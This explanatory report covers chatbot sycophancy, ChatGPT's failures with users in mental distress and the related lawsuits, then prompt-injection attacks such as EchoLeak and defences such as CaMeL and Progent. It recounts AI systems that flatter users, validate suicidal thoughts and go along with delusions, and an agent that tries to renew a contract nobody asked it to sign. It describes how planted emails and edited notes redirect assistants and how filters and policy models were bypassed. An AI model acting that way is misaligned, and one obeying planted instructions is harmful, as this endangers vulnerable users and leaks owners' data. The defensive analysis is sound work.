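Reducing flattery may also make a model seem less warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* study, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was cold, and some had come to depend on the old one. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later made GPT-5 warmer and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy,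 which would mean that warmth and sycophancy can be separated to some extent. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests.

The protesters may not have been typical users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not know which model they were using, liked GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. But their chats were short and about economic decisions, whereas many of the protesters had been talking to GPT-4o for months.

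## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

A model that agrees too readily is most dangerous to someone who is considering suicide or losing touch with reality. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards for such people sometimes failed. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, answer with empathy and direct people to a crisis line. Classifiers also blocked replies that broke these rules, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users.

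### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

These safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first talk about killing themselves, but give an answer that breaks its rules much later in the same conversation. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

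The model does not literally lose its training during a conversation, because its weights stay the same and only the text it has to continue changes. OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, but one likely cause is that each reply depends on everything before it. After hundreds of messages in an intimate or despairing tone, another message in that tone becomes a likely continuation. Developers also probably have far fewer training examples of conversations that long.

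Long conversations would be riskier than short ones even if the model's replies did not become less safe as the conversation went on. If each reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 10 replies would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. With 1,000 replies, the chance would be about 63%.

OpenAI described two other failures. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. ChatGPT could also miss distress that did not involve suicide. If someone wrote cheerfully that two nights without sleep had made them invincible and able to drive around the clock, the model might treat this as play and explore the idea with them.

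### Raine v. OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published that post, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam's parents allege that he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and that it came to encourage self-harm and even instruct him in it, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), also allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

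OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse, since its terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. It argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing", according to PC Gamer.

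No court has yet decided which account is right. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate the Raines' case with others, 12 in all, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. The families say putting emotional intimacy before safety was a design defect.

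Both accounts can be partly true, because a model can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still give harmful replies in between. A company that measured safety by counting referrals would miss those replies. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 cannot explain the case, because OpenAI began releasing it 13 days after Adam's death.

Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated suits in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints describe some guardrails as easy to get around, and treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to make users dependent. No court has tested these allegations either.

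### Retraining on clinicians' judgments

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained for conversations with people in distress. The company described the work later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

OpenAI's staff first wrote detailed guides to three kinds of conversation: those involving psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Each guide described how to recognise such a conversation and what good and bad replies looked like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed. Some wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from, while others analysed or rated different models' replies, or advised on the approach.

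The hardest judgment is often how to be kind to a user without agreeing with them. In one published example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and inserting thoughts into their mind. The retrained model acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, leads the user through a calming exercise and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. The model is also friendly to a user who prefers talking to AI over people, but encourages them to keep up their human relationships.

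When clinicians judged whether the same reply was desirable, they agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. If they rated about half of the replies undesirable, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training cannot satisfy two experts who want different replies, so the model's target is uncertain in perhaps a quarter of these cases.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
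|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in real use, against GPT-5 of August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met the guide in automated tests, August → October | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

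The percentages in the first row are shares of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million in October 2025. The 0.15% whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent therefore amounts to 1.2 million people a week. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially, because small differences in how it detects rare conversations have a large effect on the totals.

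### How much the retraining achieved

OpenAI's main claim was that poor replies had become 65% to 80% less frequent, but the company did not publish the rate it started from. If, for example, 5% of the 1.2 million people had received a poor reply in a given week before the update, that would be 60,000 people, and a 65% reduction would leave 21,000. A poor reply here means any that did not fully follow the guide, so many would have been clumsy rather than dangerous.

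Clinicians saw less improvement than the automated tests showed. On psychosis and mania, they found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. On the automated test, which compared it with the first GPT-5, failures fell by about 90%, from 73% to 8%. The two comparisons also used different conversations. But OpenAI had said that the first GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so the comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement. The two measures were closer for suicide and self-harm, where clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies and failures on the automated test fell by about 61%.

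The design of OpenAI's tests may explain part of the difference. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models had handled badly. Some of those bad replies were probably due to chance, so a different model would have scored better on the same cases even if it was no better overall. The automated graders also checked replies against the guides that OpenAI had used for training. A model can learn to follow a guide closely without becoming equally good at helping people, which makes the clinicians' smaller figures more convincing. However, OpenAI chose the clinicians and published the results itself.

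The addendum also reports other changes in the model's behaviour between August and October. The model's score for withholding self-harm instructions improved from 0.805 to 0.890, and it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA's factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The increase in hallucinations may be a side effect of the retraining, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

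OpenAI built a new test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios chosen because models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. A chart of conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions showed that the October model was safer than the older one and that its safety held up better as the conversations went on.

That did not solve the problem. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported that further training and other changes had improved safe replies by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means that safe replies became one and a half times as common, the earlier system gave them in at most two thirds of the test cases. The new test was evidently harder than the one from October. It dealt with risk that becomes clear only gradually, as when something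 the user wrote much earlier changes the meaning of a harmless-looking request.

### Routing, parental controls and other measures around the model

Retraining changed the model's weights. OpenAI also added several product-level measures, partly because a detector and the model can fail on different messages.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The software decides whether to switch models for each message, and the switch is temporary. Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected when another model answered them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions" in a post quoted by Willison and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

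OpenAI has not published the router's error rates with these announcements, but it accepts some false positives in order to find rare conversations. About 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. Even a detector that found all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag about two harmless messages for each real one. That is tolerable when the only result is an answer from a more careful model, but it would be much less tolerable if each flag led to a call to the user's family.

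**Age estimation.** OpenAI uses a system to predict which users are under 18 and moves them to a more protected version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). When in doubt, the company treats the user as a minor and lets adults prove their age. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users are under 18 and the system is right about 90% of each group. It would move 9 minors and 9 adults to the protected version and leave 1 minor in the adult one. Some of those adults would have to submit a photo or identity document to regain full access. A more lenient system would restrict fewer adults but miss more minors.

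**Parental controls.** Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's if both agree, restrict some features and be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. According to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026), Oregon's attorney general sued OpenAI for $2 billion in November 2026, alleging that inadequate age verification and parental controls had contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia.

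In August 2025, OpenAI added gentle reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. These directly address the length of conversations, but users can dismiss them, and those who most need a break may be the most likely to do so.

**Crisis contacts.** ChatGPT gives users crisis line numbers, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) OpenAI promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted person to notify. A notification can bring help to a user who ignores every suggestion to call a hotline, but it also reveals a private conversation. OpenAI's staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others and may inform the police, but in August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

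**Safety summaries** help ChatGPT recognize warning signs spread over separate conversations. A model trained for the purpose writes a short note about an earlier danger sign, and ChatGPT can use the note later if a serious concern arises. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that safe replies in such cases improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make ChatGPT wrongly treat someone as suicidal or overlook someone who is. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, which protects privacy but means ChatGPT loses older warning signs.

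### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have found that chatbots handle the clearest cases best. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND, 13 clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions and never directly answered the riskiest. At the levels in between, none of the three chatbots reliably distinguished higher risk from lower. McBain told Fortune (2025) that conversations which start innocuously "can evolve in various directions". The study could not measure this because it tested only single questions.

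*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios, each a 12-turn conversation in which a simulated user developed a delusion. The models tended to go along with the delusion instead of challenging it. They suggested help in only about 37% of the turns where it was appropriate, and did worse when the user hinted at a harmful plan without stating it. The models predate OpenAI's October update.

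In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It judged 53% of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the interface for software developers, not ChatGPT, and had tested GPT-5 before the update. The objection is fair for ChatGPT's users, but a company building its own app on the same model would not automatically get ChatGPT's routing or parental controls, so it would depend much more on the model's training.

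A 2026 study by Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with different amounts of earlier conversation about a delusion. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the delusional conversation grew, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded to the same material with stronger efforts to help. This is the best evidence that developers can use training to reduce models' weakness in long conversations, because it shows that a model can also treat a long history as a warning. However, the study used simulated users, and a real person in a crisis may write differently.

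### Character.AI and California's companion chatbot law

OpenAI tried to make one general assistant safe for everyone, whereas Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, eventually barred minors from its main feature. Emotional attachment is much of the appeal of such a service, so training the characters to discourage it would have changed the product itself.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, a decision her side welcomed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. At that stage, the judge did not accept that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

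From late November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, although they could still use its characters to make stories and videos. The ban protects minors the company correctly identifies, regardless of how the model behaves, but not teenagers who pass as adults or adults in distress.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will get users' data, except the accounts and data of those under 18, so people who confided in a character will have to trust a company they did not choose.

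California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service;
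- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not set a maximum rate of unsafe replies or require tests of long conversations. The yearly count of referrals will not show whether the surrounding replies were safe. The extra duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that does not try to estimate ages may have fewer duties.

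## The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, and designs that limit a hijacked assistant

Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys instructions planted in text that it reads. It usually involves an attacker, unlike the false answers, flattery and unsafe advice in the earlier cases. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending a single email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

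Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It answers employees' questions by retrieving their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Copilot, reports that over 10,000 businesses had adopted the assistant by mid-2024. Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, including emails from strangers.

The attack began with an email to an employee that looked like normal business but contained instructions for Copilot. It took effect when the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as the rules on leave of absence, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Retrieval then put the email into the prompt alongside internal material. Copilot could follow the instructions and write an answer that caused the employee's software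 to send internal data to the attacker. Researchers call this a *zero-click* attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the data within reach included chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations, and that Copilot's default settings left most organisations exposed.

### Three protections, each with a gap

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had built several protections around the model:

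- A classifier inspected incoming text for prompt injection. It did not flag the email, which read like a message to a person.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every form of link.
- A browser rule allowed answers to load content only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass requests on to other sites.

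If three independent layers of defense each stopped 90% of random attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But an attacker who finds a gap in each layer can combine them into an attack that may work nearly every time. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, rather than attacking at random, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

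Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May, and completed the work on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the fix took unusually long, partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, and Aim had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

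Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes, both made at the product level. Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change is more thorough, but it makes Copilot less useful, since an assistant that ignores outside email cannot summarise a customer's complaint.

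In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a similar flaw, SearchLeak, which could extract emails and files from Copilot's enterprise search after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, it combined a prompt injection with an output filter that acted too late and, again, an approved Microsoft service that passed requests on. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis had earlier reported a related flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched another Copilot leak in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

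Researchers have also extracted data in this way from other companies' assistants. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen affected assistants since 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Such a fix stops one attack, but the model still follows planted instructions, so researchers can look for another route.

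### An "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025 David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained that this keeps happening because a language model, unlike a database, has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label part of a prompt as data, or train the model to give it less weight, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. Gruss similarly said that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

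David C therefore suggests comparing prompt injection to an older problem in computer security, the *confused deputy*, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. The sender of the EchoLeak email had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in conventional software, for instance by making the program check who originally made the request. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because any text it reads may change what it does.

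The essay's advice has four parts. The first is that developers, security teams and the managers responsible for the risk should know that no product will eliminate it entirely, and should distrust any that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The second part, design, is the most important. Builders should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model has, and should limit those tools with ordinary code.

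Third, builders can make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text clearly as data. Blocking known attack phrases is much less useful, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The last part is monitoring. Attackers often need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. The company whose data is at risk can't always do this monitoring itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes a later attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which the service's own servers sent out the data, so the victim's company might have seen nothing unusual on its network.

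Other authorities have since given similar advice. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, the NCSC and four other agencies jointly released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to check that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions. OpenAI gives this advice even though it also trains its models to resist injection.

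### Private data, outside text and a way out

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data from an assistant that combines three features, which he calls the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

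The route by which data can leave is often the hardest part of the trifecta to spot. Copilot could not send emails on its own, but displaying an answer could make the employee's software contact another computer, which was enough to let data out. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves by connecting tools from different companies to one assistant. Each tool may be reasonable alone, and no single vendor can see the combination.

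Meta turned the idea into a rule for its developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's, because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

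In Meta's example, an agent that manages an inbox receives a spam email with instructions to forward private messages. The developer can remove property A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders. Removing B means running the agent without real private data, which is safe but defeats the purpose of an inbox assistant. The developer can restrict C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having the user approve each draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access.

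The outdoor shop's support assistant has all three properties, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up orders and pays refunds. The shop could limit it to the logged-in customer's orders, which would leave little for an attacker to steal. Code could reliably check payments by comparing each refund with the order and the policy.

The rule is easy to apply, but it addresses only the worst outcomes. Meta says the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or false statements, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also fits badly with agents that work in the background, because nobody is present to approve their actions.

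ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, meant for people who handle very sensitive information, mainly restricts the ways a hijacked assistant could send data out. It limits connections to external services and restricts or disables features such as live web browsing, agent mode and file downloads. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI had patched the mode after Check Point researchers used pop-up windows to get around it.

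### How CaMeL handles an email

Many useful requests need all three abilities at once. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that lets an assistant have all three but controls how data moves between them.

The design builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass on the quarantined model's results without reading them.

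Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a gap in this arrangement. If the quarantined model looks for an email address in a file that an attacker has edited, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the user's document to that address. CaMeL adds an *interpreter* to close this gap. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan step by step, tracks where every value came from, and checks rules before each action.

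Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

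```
notes    = get_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the notes and attaches a tag, which CaMeL calls a *capability*, recording their source and who may read them. Suppose an outside supplier attended the meeting and can edit the notes. The tag then marks them as untrusted.
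2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the tag of the notes.
3. It obtains the title in the same way and fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
4. Before sending, it applies the company's policy. Suppose this allows a document to go to anyone on its list of readers and requires the user's approval for anyone else. Bob is on the list, so the email goes out.

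Suppose the supplier has planted text in the notes. If the text is an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, the attack fails because the program has no step that forwards the mailbox and the quarantined model has no tools. The text might instead cause the quarantined model to return the supplier's address in place of Bob's. The program continues because this is a valid email address, but the interpreter then stops and prompts the user because the supplier is not one of the document's permitted readers.

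A third attack could succeed. The planted text might change the title so that the assistant fetches last year's salary list. If Bob is allowed to read that list, the interpreter sends it to him because doing so breaks no rule. CaMeL is weaker against false information than against planted instructions. In a July 2026 test of attacks that used falsified data, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced their success rate only from 49.1% to 23.1%.

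Dividing the work may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the notes. The company that hosts the planning model would then see the request but not the private documents.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. The agent handles email, banking, chat and travel, and some of the content it reads contains attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, none of the attacks that the design is meant to stop succeeded, but the agent used nearly three times as many tokens.

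*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's tool calls follow a program based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text may determine which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a new one. Second, the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

Neither part requires the model that reads outside text to recognise an attack. The model is no harder to deceive than before, but for actions outside the plan, the design comes close to the strictest meaning of "fixed", that the failure cannot occur.

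The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it offers no protection if somebody persuades the user to paste an attacker's text into the request. It also relies on the tags being correct, so it will mishandle a document tagged with the wrong list of readers. Narisetty and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues also demonstrated two *side channels*, or indirect ways for data to leak, in their own system. One used the errors that occur when a program stops unexpectedly.

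The guarantee does not automatically hold when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegated tasks to others, each with its own CaMeL protection. Planted text passed safely through the first agents as data, but a later agent received it as part of its instructions and obeyed it. They then designed a version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own, and 0.0% with the new version. These tests used no policies, so they measured only the first part of the guarantee. The 0.2% is reassuring about ordinary attacks, but an attacker who knows about the gap would try to exploit it.

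### What CaMeL leaves to people

CaMeL controls the assistant's actions but does not try to prevent deception in text. An email from a dishonest supplier could still make the assistant's summary list an invoice as overdue. CaMeL would stop the assistant from paying it, but the user might then do so.

EchoLeak is a borderline case, because the data left through an answer on the employee's screen. CaMeL would probably have stopped the leak only if its designers had treated displaying an answer as a way to send data and had written a policy for it. Microsoft's engineers had also seen that risk, but their rules had gaps.

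Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. OpenAI gives an example of the difficulty. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription for document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the agent's work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so a policy on payments would allow the renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

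If the policy is too strict, the assistant asks for permission so often that people start to approve requests without reading them. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection, but he is uneasy about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user writes "deal with the requests in my inbox", the planning model cannot list the steps, because the design doesn't let it read the requests. The program can handle a narrower task with a branch, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. But the email's sender still decides what goes into the calendar, unless the user approves each entry.

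The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by clicking on a screen, since the plan has to anticipate what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) proposes plans with many branches to deal with this. Three agents had five attempts at each of 60 tasks and completed 65% to 68% of the tasks at least once. But more branches give an attacker more ways to steer the agent while it still follows the plan, and the researchers had to add defences against this.

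Simpler designs make the same trade. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so text in those results cannot affect it. A shop could use this for a bot that opens the returns form or the order page. In *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text, although that text can still change the details of a call. In *map-reduce*, a separate model instance reads each document, so text planted in one cannot influence how the system reads the others.

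All six patterns work by preventing the agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. This is a small loss for a bot with one job, but it may be too restrictive for a general assistant, whose appeal is that it can do almost anything.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well against them and still be easy to beat. Narisetty and colleagues describe twelve earlier defences that relied on classifiers, special prompts or training. The reported attack success rates were mostly near zero, but when other researchers tailored attacks to each defence, most of the twelve let through more than 90%. Designs like CaMeL had received much less testing of this kind.

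In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested one of them, Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the task allows. A language model writes and updates these rules, and it is the only part of Progent that is not ordinary code. The attack targeted this model, disguising the harmful action as a harmless, necessary step so that the model would permit it.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
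|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team used only one small model and one handwritten attack, and the disguise may also have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. The team's company, LaunchSafe, is also developing security tools of this type. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and each one took about 15 times as many model calls.

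*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader test from the same month, points to a similar conclusion. It covered ten defences and five models, using a language model to rewrite attacks repeatedly based only on whether each attempt had succeeded. One classifier had blocked every standard attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks got past it. Five defences had stopped almost all the standard attacks on that agent, but only Progent also stopped almost all the rewritten ones. Defences that restrict an agent's actions generally held up best, but they often made the agent considerably less useful.

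The results also depend on how faithfully a company implements the design. In October 2026, *INFUSE* tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that run commands on a computer, and neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. The CaMeL version still based its policy only on the user's request, but it did not fully separate the two models. The finding is not evidence against CaMeL itself, but it suggests that adopting only part of the design may not protect an agent.

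Ma and colleagues found that the user's wording also matters. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the agent to follow whatever instructions a message contained than when the user specified the action. People often give an assistant vague requests because they don't want to deal with the details, but CaMeL has the most trouble writing a plan in advance for such requests.

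## Browser agents: training models to ignore hidden instructions

CaMeL requires an agent to plan its steps in advance, which a browser agent can rarely do. To find and book a cheap flight, for example, it has to read pages that nobody has checked and choose its next step based on what it finds.

Agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, views pages, clicks and types as the user would, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, works similarly. Any page, advertisement or email might contain an attacker's instruction, and an agent that obeyed it could forward tax documents or send money. Both companies put checks around the model, but they also try to fix the flaw in the model itself by training it to ignore such instructions.

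### Whose instructions count

This training starts from an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority that runs from the developer's own rules down to the user's requests. The model should treat web pages, emails and files, which come last, as information and not follow any instructions in them.

The software labels each piece of text with its source before joining the pieces into one prompt. Chen, Peng and colleagues explain in *SecPO* (2026) that well-written software does not let a web page change its own label. An attacker can still add text that looks like a label, and even a correct label helps only if the model has learned to respect it.

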